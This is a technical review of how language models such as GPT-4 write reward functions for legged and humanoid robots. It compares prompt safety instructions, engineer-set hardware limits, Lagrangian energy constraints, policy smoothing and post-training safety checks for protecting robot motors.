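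The best configuration was chosen from 16 tested on the same track, while the human design had a single try, so the average is a fairer basis for comparison. It is about 26 per cent faster than the human design, though the spreads overlap. Ma and colleagues also tested the best policy on artificial grass, on an outdoor pavement and with socks on the robot's legs, and it matched or beat the human-designed one each time.

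Ma and colleagues write that the exact ordering in this comparison "is of less importance", because language models and people arrive at their designs so differently. They wanted to know whether DrEureka is useful on a task that researchers had already worked on for a long time. The training also differed, since the human-designed reward trains a policy to follow a range of speeds that a curriculum gradually raises, only one of which was used in the test, while DrEureka's policies had to learn only 2 m/s.

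In simulation, Ma and colleagues also trained with both rewards under the same human-designed randomization. The policy trained with DrEureka's reward needed fewer samples and performed better by the end of training, while the policy trained with the human reward made little progress without its curriculum. On the real robot, the two rewards gave nearly the same speed under that randomization, 1.35 m/s with DrEureka's and 1.32 m/s with the human one. The evidence that GPT-4 wrote a better reward than the engineers is therefore weak, but there is decent evidence that it wrote one about as good with far less human effort.

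These runs provide little evidence about wear, because at 1.83 m/s the robot covers 5 metres in less than three seconds, and a motor hardly warms up in that time. A completed run does show that the robot stayed upright and that its controller did not cut the power. The paper compares real-world torque only between randomization settings that share a reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instruction reduced motor load.

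### Can a language model balance the terms?

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that a language model should set the size of its own penalties. It used Eureka's loop to write rewards for turning an object in the fingers of a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus outside the model's code. Field and colleagues argue that this can hamper learning because the scale of the generated rewards varies so widely. They instead gave the model two variables, a success bonus and a penalty for ending the episode early, and let it scale both inside its own formula.

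One experiment tested this with five language models and 2,000 generated rewards. When the models could not scale the bonus and penalty, none of them solved the task. When they could, and the prompt also listed every variable in the simulator, GPT-4o's rewards had a solve rate of 84 per cent and the other models' had rates between 10 and 31 per cent. These results support what is essentially DrEureka's criticism of terms that someone adds from outside.

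Still, a success bonus and a penalty for losing the object are easy terms to balance. The task score in this experiment counted successful turns, and losing the object ended the count. If the model sets the drop penalty well, the score goes up and the search keeps that reward. The score rarely improves in the same way when a torque penalty is set well, so a model that balances success and drop terms well may balance torque penalties badly.

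Even in Text2Touch, the hand trained on GPT-4o's best reward turned the object faster in simulation but ended its episodes sooner than the hand trained on the human-written reward. It made 5.46 turns per episode against 4.92, and its episodes lasted 24.4 seconds against 27.2. On the real hand, Field and colleagues report faster and more stable turning than the baseline. Their task description did not ask for smooth or safe motion, and they found that overly detailed descriptions brought in unwanted human biases. This counts against the view that a safety instruction is always necessary. But they trained the real hand's policy to imitate the simulated one with a procedure taken unchanged from the human baseline, and this procedure may account for some of the stability.

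*MAPL* (2026), a paper on reward learning for legged robots, is more skeptical. It says language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, and concludes that methods such as Eureka's still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning on complex tasks. In its proposed method, the language model compares pairs of recorded motions on several objectives, and a scoring model learns the reward from those comparisons. The criticism appears in a review of earlier work, without an accompanying experiment, so it should carry less weight than the Text2Touch results.

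DrEureka provides a small piece of evidence for this view. In the prompt for its yoga-ball task, Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the weight on any torque term should be near 0.00001. They gave the number because torque in that simulator comes from a black-box model, so its scale is hard to infer from the code. The prompt writer thus had to supply the order of magnitude for the term that most directly protects the motors.

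Another approach has the language model choose what to measure and sets the thresholds from recorded data. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 write rules for Google's four-legged Barkour robot, such as "the height of the centre of mass stays above a minimum", with the threshold left blank. They filled in the thresholds from 50 recorded runs by expert policies in each range of speeds, and discarded any rule that the experts broke more than half the time. The reward depends on how far the robot is from breaking each rule.

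The method needs experts that can already do the task, so it would not help with a task that no robot has yet learned. It also did not clearly beat people. When Atasever and colleagues prescribed a gait for each range of speeds, their earlier hand-written rules gave the most consistent results.

### Candidates still compete on task score

The safety instruction changes the rewards that GPT-4 proposes, but DrEureka still ranks them by task score alone, as Eureka does. The scores for its three tasks (running, turning a cube and balancing on a ball) don't measure anything about the motors.

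Suppose two rewards in a batch both contain a height factor, one with a coefficient of 5 and the other with 0.5. When the torso is 0.1 m too low, the first factor multiplies the reward by 0.61 and the second by 0.95. Both rewards follow the instruction. If the looser one lets the robot run slightly closer to 2 m/s, it is selected, and GPT-4 bases the next 16 rewards on it. Over five rounds, selection like this could weaken a safety term until it has almost no effect, even though it still appears in the code.

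There are reasons to doubt that selection weakened the safety terms on the Go1. GPT-4 receives the safety instruction again in every round, so it can restore terms that selection has weakened. The final reward had a strong height factor, and its policy was slower in simulation than the one trained without the instruction. If the ranking had outweighed the instruction, the search would probably have moved towards the faster, dragging gait. In the example log that Ma and colleagues print, from the yoga-ball task, GPT-4 increased the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5 between two rounds. But one log and one final reward aren't enough to settle the question. A better test would track the strength of each safety term across all 80 rewards in several searches.

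The comparison with and without the instruction is also narrow. It covers one running task on one robot, and the text that Ma and colleagues removed included both the general request for steadiness and the specific posture targets. If the posture targets provided most of the protection, as the formulas suggest, an engineer who writes "please be safe" without naming a specific failure shouldn't expect the same protection. On the project's web page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (2024), Ma and colleagues call the instruction critical for producing rewards safe enough to deploy. That seems right for their prompt and the Go1, but it is much less certain for safety instructions in general.

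Newer language models have not removed the problem with ranking. Atasever and colleagues also trained two policies without prescribing a gait, one using rules written by GPT-5.5 and the other using reward code it wrote directly. Both policies survived every test and met the commanded speed from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s. But at 0.3 m/s the robot kept moving its legs at a high rate, in a pattern close to bounding, and its body bobbed up and down, which looked unnatural on video. A run passed if its average forward speed was within 15 per cent of the command, so the bobbing did not affect the result. Atasever and colleagues conclude that such high scores do not guarantee appropriate control.

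An energy measure might not have caught it either, because the same two policies used the least energy per metre, relative to the robot's weight, at most of the tested speeds. A ranking that combined speed with energy might therefore have favored them even more strongly.

When the prompt prescribed a gait for each speed range, the policy trained on GPT-5.5's direct reward code fell or otherwise ended early in every run at 1.9 m/s and above, speeds it had handled when the gait was free. With rewards built on Qwen 3.6's rules, the robot kept running at every speed and used the requested gait at high speeds, but not at several lower ones. Extra instructions can therefore reduce task performance, by an amount that depends on the model. All of these tests were in simulation.

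Two suggestions by Ma and colleagues bear on the ranking objection, though they do not answer it directly. On DrEureka's web page, they propose giving the language model feedback from failures on the real robot, which would add information the simulated score lacks. Their earlier Eureka paper lists the need for an easily defined task score as a limitation and addresses it with a variant in which a person's comments steer the search. A person watching the video would notice a dragging hip at once, but this takes time in every round, and the method was meant to reduce such human effort.

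Lee, Subramanian and colleagues go further in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, where they judge their reward-writing agent mainly by how well the resulting behaviour matches what people intended. The agent designs rewards for tasks such as inserting a charger and delivering a package with the whole body. They accept that its raw success rate is lower than Eureka's on some tasks. A search that protects motors would probably also have lower success rates, because it should reject some of the highest-scoring policies.

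## The case for hardware limits set by engineers

DrEureka lets GPT-4 decide how strongly a reward protects the robot. There is a case for letting GPT-4 describe the task while engineers set the hardware limits. A motor's maximum torque, a joint's range and the temperature at which a winding fails stay the same whether the robot runs, climbs stairs or balances on a ball. Engineers can get these values from a data sheet or a bench test, while a language model that has read only the task description and the simulator's code has to guess them.

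### Fixed penalties on top of a generated reward

The simplest arrangement is to add hand-written terms to the rewards a language model writes. *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this when training a two-legged robot, the Berkeley Humanoid, to follow commands for speed and direction. GPT-4 Turbo splits the job into at most five tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with slow steps. It writes up to five rewards for each task, and training continues from the previous task's policy. The model then picks the best of the resulting policies.

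GPT-4 Turbo's rewards covered speed, posture and torque. To make the motion safe on the real robot, Ryu and colleagues added their own terms penalizing high-frequency commands and sliding. The model might not have caught trembling on its own. CurricuLLM has no task score, so GPT-4 Turbo judges the policies from statistics of a test run, and in the printed example each joint's velocity appears only as an average over the run. A joint that shakes back and forth has an average velocity near zero, so a trembling policy can look the same as a smooth one in these statistics.

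The model wrote its own torque penalty. The example code shows how the penalty's weights changed between the easiest task and the hardest.

| Term in the generated reward | Weight, first task (up to 0.5 m/s) | Weight, final task (up to 2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forward or sideways speed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error in turning speed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Body tilt | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Error in body height | 0.05 | 0.025 |
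| Total torque | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bonus for not having fallen | 1.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo cut the torque penalty to a tenth, citing "necessary torques during dynamic movements" in a code comment. This makes sense for the task, since running takes more torque than shuffling. But the motors are the same in both tasks, and the penalty ended up weakest where they work hardest. A term that engineers fix in advance doesn't weaken when the task changes.

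In simulation, the CurricuLLM policy performed nearly as well as one trained on a hand-tuned reward. Its speed error was 0.46 m/s, compared with 0.41 m/s, and 8.8 per cent of its episodes ended within two seconds, compared with 7.3 per cent. On the real humanoid it followed commands accurately up to 1 m/s, half the speed it had trained for. Ryu and colleagues attribute the lower speed to hardware restrictions, not the policy. They did not test a version without their added terms and did not report torque or vibration, so we can't tell how much protection those terms gave.

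A sharper test of a single added term comes from the Unitree Go2. Hausdörfer, von Rohr and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion*, used a language model to make demonstrations instead of rewards. Claude 3 Opus wrote simple controllers that moved a simulated robot's feet through a trot, a walk or a stair climb. It adjusted each one over about ten attempts, with two human interventions on average. The robot then learned from a reward with two parts, one for following the commanded speed (weight 0.67) and one for matching the joint angles q of the demonstration (weight 0.33):

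exp(−Σ (q_demo − q)²)

They also trained a small network on the demonstrated commands and had the policy act mostly through it, which kept the robot close to movements Claude's controller had already used.

Hausdörfer and colleagues ran two versions of the trot on the real Go2. One set target angles 50 times a second, which a PD controller turned into torques, and it worked without any further terms. The other set the torques directly, 500 times a second, and the robot vibrated at high frequency. Adding one term, an action-rate penalty, stopped the vibration.

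The demonstrations had not prevented the tremble because the matching term compares only joint angles. If the torque on a joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² flips between +5 and −5 N·m every 2 milliseconds, the joint moves only about 0.0002 radians between flips. The matching term then falls by less than a millionth, although the motor heats as if it were holding a steady 5 N·m. When the commands were target angles, their slower rate and the damping in the PD formula probably absorbed most of such a tremble. The published evidence is a torque recording from one calf joint and a video, but the comparison is direct because the two torque-control runs differ in only one term.

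A similar problem had appeared with robot arms a year earlier. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chose the weights and target values for a fixed set of reward terms, such as the height of the robot's body. A planner, rather than a trained policy, then searched a simulator in real time for the commands that would score best, repeating the search at every step. The system handled 90 per cent of 17 simulated tasks, nine for a quadruped and eight for an arm with a robot hand.

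When Yu and colleagues turned to a real arm, the planner's movements were too dynamic for the hardware, and none of the reward terms GPT-4 could choose from had prevented this. They designed an extra term by hand to encourage steady and stable movement, and with it the arm pushed and grasped objects. The choice of planner may have contributed to the problem. For the simulated hand, they used a method that samples many possible command sequences, which explores well but produces rougher motion than the planner they used for the quadruped.

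The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the size of the rest of the reward, and this matters more for generated rewards than for human-written ones. A penalty of 0.1 per step is a tenth of the maximum of DrEureka's running reward. In the Eureka humanoid reward whose speed term averaged about 204, it is 0.05 per cent of that term. An engineer who adds the same penalty to all 80 rewards in a search will therefore protect the motors under some of them and hardly at all under others. The less protective rewards may also rank higher, because robots trained on them are freer to use high torque. Ryu and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the model rescaled sensor values, so that the terms start out at comparable sizes, but the model can still choose large weights.

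### A limit instead of a weight

An engineer can avoid choosing a weight by stating the limit itself. Training then solves a constrained problem:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R is the total reward that the policy π can expect, J_C is the expected cost, such as energy, and b is the limit. A common way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which folds the cost back into the objective:

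J_R − λ × (J_C − b)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the weight of a penalty, and training adjusts it after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (J_C − b))

where β is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 60 joules, β is 0.001 and λ starts at zero. A policy that uses 100 J is 40 J over, so λ rises by 0.04. After 25 such rounds λ is 1, and each extra joule now costs the policy one unit of reward. If the policy then gets down to 50 J, λ falls by 0.01 a round, and the penalty relaxes. When the robot is comfortably under its limit, λ goes to zero and the limit has no effect on the motion.

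The result is still a penalty, but training sets its weight, and the engineer supplies only b. The multiplier also adapts to the size of the reward. With a reward of 200 per step, λ would keep rising until the energy came down, whereas a fixed weight would stay too small. In theory, this makes constraints well suited to rewards written by a language model, but the main experiments with constraints use human-written rewards.

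The approach has a history on four-legged robots. *Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) belongs to a line of work in which researchers moved reward terms into constraints to reduce the number of weights they had to tune. *ECO* extends it to a small walking humanoid called BRUCE, which is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. (The multiplier update in the paper has a minus sign in front of β, which appears to be a misprint, because its text describes the multiplier rising when energy use is too high.)

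ECO limits the mechanical energy the leg motors use in a 24-second episode, calculated from their power, Σ |τ × q̇|. At a walking speed of 0.1 m/s the budget is 60 J, an average of 2.5 watts. A second constraint keeps the gait symmetrical by comparing the policy's command in a given situation with its command in the mirror image of that situation. The method replaces only part of the usual list of reward terms. Twelve ordinary terms remain, including fixed penalties for abrupt commands, hard footfalls and self-collision.

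ECO found its energy budget by trial. A policy from ordinary training used about 100 J. ECO trained policies with budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and looked for the lowest at which, within 1,500 training rounds, the robot stayed up about as long as it did under the ordinary policy. That was 60 J, and the search took around four hours. ECO reports that, with finer steps, a budget of about 50 J also works.

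The comparison runs used ordinary training with an energy penalty, at nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. With small weights the robot's energy use stayed high, and with large ones the robot often fell. None gave a satisfactory balance. This is a little surprising, because the constrained method also ends up applying a penalty with some weight, and a fixed weight near that value should do about as well. Timing may explain the difference. The constraint's multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can learn to walk before the energy penalty becomes large. A fixed penalty applies in full from the beginning, when every movement is clumsy and uses a lot of energy.

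On the real robot, the researchers compared three controllers at similar speeds, over ten runs of ten seconds each.

| Controller on the real BRUCE | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive control with a physics model | 0.124 ± 0.007 | 9.12 ± 5.00 |
| Ordinary training with an energy penalty | 0.126 ± 0.009 | 3.91 ± 1.82 |
| ECO | 0.122 ± 0.009 | 1.75 ± 0.85 |

ECO used less than half the power of ordinary training and about a fifth of the power of predictive control. (The paper claims factors of 2.3 and 6, but the averages in its table give 2.2 and 5.2.) In simulated push tests, ECO was about as hard to knock over as the ordinary policy, so the saving did not come from a weaker gait. BRUCE also walked with straighter knees and less knee torque, at least in the single run plotted. It did not settle into a crouch that heats the motors, although a limit on mechanical power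 alone would have allowed one.

An average budget does little to prevent spikes, however. If one of BRUCE's leg motors produces its peak torque of 10.5 N·m while turning at 2 radians a second, it uses 21 watts. In a tenth of a second, that comes to 2.1 J, or 3.5 per cent of the episode's budget, and the policy can easily save that much elsewhere. Peak torque, impacts and joint speed would each need their own limit.

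Enforcing many limits at once is hard on a humanoid. The ECO researchers tried five constraints, adding self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance to energy and symmetry. The robot fell much sooner than with two constraints, and none of the training methods they tried met the limit on self-collision. Removing constraints one by one improved the walking, but the version with three still did not match the version with two. The researchers offer three explanations. The costs differ greatly in size, and the network that estimates them learns the small ones slowly. Joint angles alone make it hard to predict when two parts of the body will touch. A two-legged robot also balances on a much smaller area than a four-legged one, so fewer motions satisfy every limit at once. The method is not yet proven for a full list of motor limits on a humanoid.

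### Smoothing the policy network

Some of the trembling on real robots comes from the policy network rather than the reward. A policy can be so sensitive that a little noise in a joint sensor changes its command a lot. The next reading is slightly different, so the command changes again, and the leg shakes. An action-rate penalty in the reward discourages this indirectly, because the learning algorithm has to discover which changes to the network would avoid the penalty. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) acts on the network directly. It excludes reward smoothness terms from its comparison of methods because their effect depends heavily on the other reward terms and is rarely sufficient.

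Mathematically, a smooth policy is one with a small Lipschitz constant, an upper bound K on how fast the output can change with the input:

(change in command) / (change in state) ≤ K

A low K everywhere would make the robot sluggish, since it sometimes has to react sharply, as when it stumbles. The method therefore asks for smoothness only between neighbouring moments. For a state s in the training data and the state s′ that followed it, it picks a probe state nearby:

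s̃ = s + ε × (s′ − s)

where each number in ε is random between −1 and 1. It then adds a term to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimizes. The term grows with the difference between the policy's output at s and at s̃, and its weight is larger for closer probes. Nothing changes in the reward, so the same term could be used with any reward that a language model proposes.

Kobayashi introduced this idea in 2022, but the original version smoothed very little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trace the failure to three flaws. First, the original measured a probe's distance by the largest number in ε. With a robot state of 45 numbers, that largest number averages 45/46, or about 0.98, so nearly every probe counted as far away and received close to the minimum weight. The new version corrects the distance so that, with their settings, the average weight is about ten times the minimum. Second, the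 original's measure of the difference between outputs levels off when they are very far apart, so it gave almost no correction to the worst jumps. Third, the original averaged over all the data, so a few violent jumps had little effect among many calm moments. The new version gives the violent jumps more weight.

The hardware test used a Unitree Go2 and the manufacturer's training code, whose reward already includes smoothness terms. The robot ran a sequence of six short commands ten times: forwards, backwards, left, right and turning each way. By the end of training, the smoothed policy followed the commands about as well as the ordinary one. It had lower joint speeds and torques, did less mechanical work and landed more softly, as judged by the vertical acceleration of the body. When the researchers removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the ordinary policy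 fell over and the smoothed one stayed upright. That last comparison comes from a video, and the paper does not give the number of trials.

Both policies had learned with the manufacturer's smoothness penalties, so the experiment suggests that ordinary penalties left a good deal of unnecessary motion. It doesn't suggest that engineers can drop these penalties. The ten trials total about two minutes of walking, which is too short to reveal overheating.

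Smoothing also doesn't guarantee gentle motion. In some of the simulated tasks, the smoothed policy's commands changed more gradually than the unsmoothed policy's but were larger. Under this method, a robot could still push hard and steadily against its own motors, as the Fetch arm in the Stanford project seems to have done. On a simulated four-legged "ant" whose goal is to run as fast as possible, stronger smoothing gave smoother motion but lower scores. Somebody therefore also has to choose how strong the smoothing should be. For the Go2, Kobayashi and Yamanaka reduced it to a tenth of its earlier value so that the robot would learn efficiently.

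### Rules from a language model, numbers from data

The Barkour pipeline of Atasever and colleagues, with rules from a language model and thresholds from expert runs, divides the work differently. The rules use Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over a stretch of time. A torque rule for Barkour's twelve joints reads

always, within the last H steps: |τ| ≤ 18 N·m for every joint

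where 18 N·m is the peak output of the motors. Each rule also produces a number, its robustness, which measures how far the robot is from breaking it. For the torque rule this is the smallest margin that any joint had at any moment in the window. If the highest torque in the window was 15 N·m, the robustness is 3. At 19 N·m it would be −1.

When a rule has no data-sheet number, the fitting procedure sets minimums, such as the lowest allowed body height, from the low end of what the experts did, and maximums, such as the largest allowed speed error, from the high end. The reward groups the margins into safety, command tracking and gait, and passes each group through the tanh function, which levels off at 1. Designers still have to choose the weights of the three groups.

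This arrangement follows the principle that a model should not invent physical numbers, since the torque rule takes its number from the hardware. But because the reward levels off, the rule does little to encourage cool running. If torque were the only rule in its group, a worst torque of 16 N·m would earn tanh(2), or 96 per cent of the maximum, and 10 N·m would earn practically all of it. Yet a motor produces 2.6 times as much heat holding 16 N·m as it does holding 10 N·m. A rule set at the motor's peak rating guards against commands beyond that rating but does not limit the heat from long, heavy work.

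Lengthening the window mostly made training worse. With a window of one control step, or 0.02 seconds, the policy trained with Qwen 3.6's gait rules followed every commanded speed. With 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, it followed 28 per cent of them. Atasever and colleagues explain that the worst moment in a long window keeps lowering the reward after the robot has corrected itself, so the learning algorithm struggles to connect the penalty with its cause. To limit motor heat without a long window, this kind of rule would have to use a predicted temperature, as Ségas and colleagues' Go2 penalty does.

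Limits fitted to expert data also reflect the experts' habits. If the expert policies tremble, the fitted limit will allow trembling. If the experts were rough, the filter that removes any rule they usually break could remove a protective one, such as a limit on torque changes. The researchers did not observe this, but it follows from how the filter works. The limits did not, however, restrict the robot to what the experts could do. The policy trained on Qwen's gait rules successfully followed all the commands at 1.9 m/s and above, while the experts followed none of them accurately enough to count as successful.

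The language model still chooses the rules, and its choice matters. When the researchers did not prescribe a gait, the policy trained with Qwen's rules ended every run early from 1.6 m/s upwards, although the numbers in those rules came from the same fitting procedure as GPT-5.5's. The rules also didn't save energy compared with an adaptation of *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model writes the reward code directly, including its numbers. At 0.3 m/s with a prescribed gait, energy use relative to the robot's weight and the distance it covered was 1.10 with the direct code, 1.96 with GPT-5.5's rules and 2.10 with human-written rules. All three policies used the requested gait. At 1.9 m/s and above, only the human-written rules worked. The direct-code policy ended every run early, and the policy trained with GPT-5.5's rules stayed up but missed the commanded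 speed. All of these results come from simulation, and whether limits set this way protect a real motor is still untested.

### Too much caution, and the choice of units

The main objection to limits from outside the reward comes from DrEureka, which argues that a penalty set without regard to the other reward terms can make the robot too cautious to do its job. The evidence supports this for rewards written by human engineers as much as for those written by language models. When Ryu and colleagues added a bonus for staying upright to the human-tuned reward for the Berkeley Humanoid, the robot learned to stand still and ignore its commands. Only 0.5 per cent of its episodes ended in the first two seconds, but its average speed error was 1.37 m/s. Although an upright bonus is not a motor penalty, it upsets the balance between the terms in the same way, by rewarding the safe choice more than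 the task.

GPT-4 Turbo's own reward for the same robot contains an even more lopsided trade-off. In the final task, a robot that ignores a command of 1 m/s loses 0.2 per step, while a robot that falls loses 1.5 for every step it would have stayed up. A rule that Ryu and colleagues added by hand counters this by ending the episode when the robot's tracking error has built up too far, so a robot that stands still also loses the bonus for staying up. Engineers can therefore also use a hard limit to keep a robot from being too cautious to do its task.

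Constraints do not remove the problem, since an energy budget can be too tight. In the first round of ECO's search, the robot did not learn to walk as steadily within the same training time when the budget was below 60 J. Another method of enforcing the constraints met the energy limit only after the researchers raised its fixed coefficient tenfold, and the robot then became so conservative that its episodes got shorter.

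The argument for constraints is that a threshold in physical units is easier to set than a weight. ECO's comparison is good evidence for this. Trying five evenly spaced energy budgets was enough to find a workable one, while none of the nine weights tried worked. One plausible reason is that a budget of 60 J means the same thing after someone changes another reward term, while a weight may need tuning again. This matters a great deal when a language model rewrites the reward dozens of times in one search. Another plausible reason is that when a budget fails, the engineer can see how many joules the robot was over. The result also didn't depend much on the method's settings. Multiplier step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all brought energy use to about 60 J.

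But an energy budget is a poor example of a hardware limit, because it changes with the task. ECO raises its budget from 60 J at 0.1 m/s to 70 J at 0.15 m/s and 80 J at 0.2 m/s, because faster walking takes more power. It suggests relaxing the budget further for stairs, since the robot has to lift its feet higher. The 60 J figure also came from a search for the lowest energy at which BRUCE could walk well, so it doesn't show what the robot's motors can withstand. Using the method on a new task requires another search, which starts from a policy that can already do the task.

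The limits that belong to the machine are peak torque, the range of each joint and the temperature at which the motor shuts down. The first two are easy to write into training. Temperature matters most for long runs and is the hardest to include, because the policy needs a thermal model, such as the one Ségas and colleagues measured for the Go2, to relate its current torque command to the shutdown temperature. A language model could not have found that thermal model in the simulator's code.

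Even a complete set of motor limits would allow some damaging motions. A robot can drag its hip along the floor with modest torque, little energy and smooth commands. A limit on body height would rule this out, and the Barkour rules include one. But the right height depends on the task, since a limit that suits running would stop the same robot from crawling under a table.

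## The case for testing each candidate and feeding failures back

Prompts and hardware limits depend on somebody naming the bad motion in advance. An engineer who limits torque and energy may not think of a dragging hip, and a prompt that fixes the torso height may not rule out hopping on one leg. Some researchers accept that bad motions will get through, so they test the promising policies after training and send the language model a report of what went wrong.

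Yao, He and colleagues (2024), in *AnyBipe*, built such a system for two-legged robots. They criticise Eureka for missing the differences between the training simulator and the real machine, and consider DrEureka's safety measures insufficient for walking on two legs. In AnyBipe a program does the testing, whereas other researchers have had a person or a language model judge the motion.

### How AnyBipe tests a policy

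AnyBipe reuses Eureka's search, with five rounds of 16 rewards, and adds a section on "coding restrictions" to the prompt that covers contact forces, joint limits and torque limits. The prompt also gives figures such as the robot's body height and the average time a foot spends in the air, and a table of the simulator's variables to keep the language model from inventing others.

Each reward trains a policy in the Isaac Gym simulator. The first rewards in a search are often badly scaled, which slows learning, so training also pulls the policy towards a reference policy. The reference can be a conventional controller, an earlier policy or a simple sine-wave motion. After each round, the best new policy becomes the reference if it passes a safety check.

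The three highest-scoring policies of the 16 go on to the tests. The default score multiplies how long the robot stayed up by how well it followed the commanded speed and turning rate. Users can add weighted measures of their own, but nothing in the default score concerns the motors, so a policy that is gentle on them but ranks fourth is never tested.

Testing begins in a second simulator, Gazebo or MuJoCo. A gait that relies on an error in one simulator's model of foot contact is less likely to work in another. A script records joint speeds, torques and body motion, then recalculates the reward terms using a user-supplied table that matches the two simulators' variables. In one run, a turning term scored 0.77 in Isaac Gym and 0.65 in Gazebo. The language model receives both scores so it can identify which terms depend on the simulator.

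The recordings also go through the safety check, which has two levels.

| Level | Faults |
|---|---|
| Base | Falling, exceeding joint limits, exceeding torque limits, self-collision |
| Warning | High action rate, high total torque, large body tilt, hard foot contacts |

The user writes this check from a template. A base fault keeps the policy off the robot. A policy with only warnings counts as deployable, so a trembling command or high total torque doesn't stop a run.

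If the policy passes, a script compiles it and starts it on the real robot, where sensors supply the same kinds of data. A person can watch and stop the run, and the script records any such stop as a failure. Yao and colleagues recommend a supervisor for this stage, although the system can run without one.

The language model then receives the results as text, including error messages from crashed code, the values of the reward terms in training, in the second simulator and on the robot, and the names of the safety tests that a policy failed. In an example dialogue from Yao and colleagues, the model adds a penalty after receiving a report that one policy exceeded its torque limits.

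Unlike a penalty inside the reward, a test after training doesn't have to be weighted against the speed term, so a strict torque test can't teach the robot to stand still. Each policy that fails the test wastes a training run, but AnyBipe finished 80 runs in eight hours on four graphics cards, so the waste is acceptable in simulation.

### Three bipeds, one on hardware

Yao and colleagues tried AnyBipe on three robots, but only the P1 ran on hardware. The P1, made by LimX Dynamics, has six motors and feet that end in points. The other two are humanoids with only their legs active: the Unitree H1, with ten leg joints, and a robot from the company Turin, with twelve. In the full runs, GPT-4o wrote the rewards for the P1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the H1 and DeepSeek-R1 for the Turin robot.

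To measure how well the safety check works, they generated 240 rewards per robot over three complete searches.

| Robot | Passed the base tests | Passed with no warnings | Best task score, first round | Best task score, last round | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 58.7% | 26.2% | 14.7 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| H1 | 65.4% | 18.8% | 0.01 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| Turin | 52.9% | 15.4% | 10.2 | 67.0 | none |

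(The maximum score differs between robots, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

Out of 240 candidates, roughly 99 failed the base tests for the P1, 83 for the H1 and 113 for the Turin robot. About one candidate in five passed without a warning. The prompt covered joint and torque limits every time, so these figures are good evidence that a prompt alone is not enough. But the failure counts overstate the number of dangerous gaits, because they include the weak first rounds, simple falls and probably rewards whose code never ran.

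The check agreed well with human judgement. Yao and colleagues evaluated each policy's behaviour in simulation by hand and compared their verdicts with the program's. Of the policies that passed the base tests, the human judges accepted 94 per cent for the P1, all for the H1 and 98 per cent for the Turin robot. Agreement was weaker for the Turin robot's policies that passed without warnings, of which the judges rejected about one in six. The comparison covered only simulated behaviour, so it doesn't establish how often the check is right about a real motor.

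The best policy's faults became milder over the five rounds. The Turin robot at first jumped rapidly and fell, then jumped without falling, then walked too fast, and finally walked normally. The P1's best policy at first fell and exceeded its joint limits, then drew warnings about tilt and total torque, then a warning about action rate, and in the last round no warnings.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the safety reports. Plain Eureka also improves from round to round without any safety check, and Yao and colleagues did not run AnyBipe without the reports. Their headline gain of 33 per cent over the human reward on the P1 compares the best of 16 policies with a single human design. The average policy in the last round was about 8 per cent better.

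On the real P1, the best policy walked at 0.86 m/s when commanded to walk at 1.0 m/s, and it stayed up for the full 30 seconds. Yao and colleagues also show the robot on carpet, on hard and soft ground, and on stairs. The policy did badly at standing still, a problem that had barely appeared in Gazebo. The penalty for moving when the robot should stand was 5.35 in Isaac Gym, 6.16 in Gazebo and 11.20 in reality, where the robot held still for only 5.8 of the 30 seconds.

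Yao and colleagues had not implemented the tests for self-collision and hard foot contacts on the P1, because they could extract contacts only in MuJoCo and the P1 used Gazebo. The only robot they ran on hardware therefore had the weakest safety check. They also publish no torque or temperature readings from it, so the run shows that the policy could walk but provides little evidence about wear.

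### A person who describes the fault

A program can test only for faults that somebody has already written down, but a person watching a video may recognise a fault that nobody expected. Ma and colleagues tried human feedback on a small scale with a variant of Eureka, which they used to teach a simulated humanoid to run. A person steered it with comments in everyday language, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

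| Round | Main changes to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays for forward speed; subtracts for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | Forward jumps from a squat |
| 2 | Adds payments for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | A "duck walk" with the torso very low |
| 3 | Doubles the upright payment, adds a penalty for a low torso and a payment for height | Hopping on one foot |
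| 4 | Adds penalties for unequal use of the legs and fast rotation; drops both height terms | The person asks for the low-torso penalty back |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | Final reward |

The reward that produced the squat jumps already had penalties for energy use and joint limits, two of the standard hardware terms, but it still allowed a motion that would pound a real robot's knees at every landing.

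In the fourth round, GPT-4 corrected one fault but removed the protection against another. The person noticed and asked for the low-torso penalty back. GPT-4 restored it but not the reward for height, which it had dropped at the same time and nobody had mentioned. To catch that omission, the person had to read the code or GPT-4's summary of it, so some of the reward design work returned to the person.

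Watching the motion doesn't reveal every error in the code, either. The penalty for jumping counts certain zero readings across all the simulated robots and subtracts the same total from each robot's reward. A robot that jumps therefore loses no more than one that keeps a foot down. This may help explain why robots could still gain reward by hopping, although the person's later comments led to a different penalty that dealt with the hopping.

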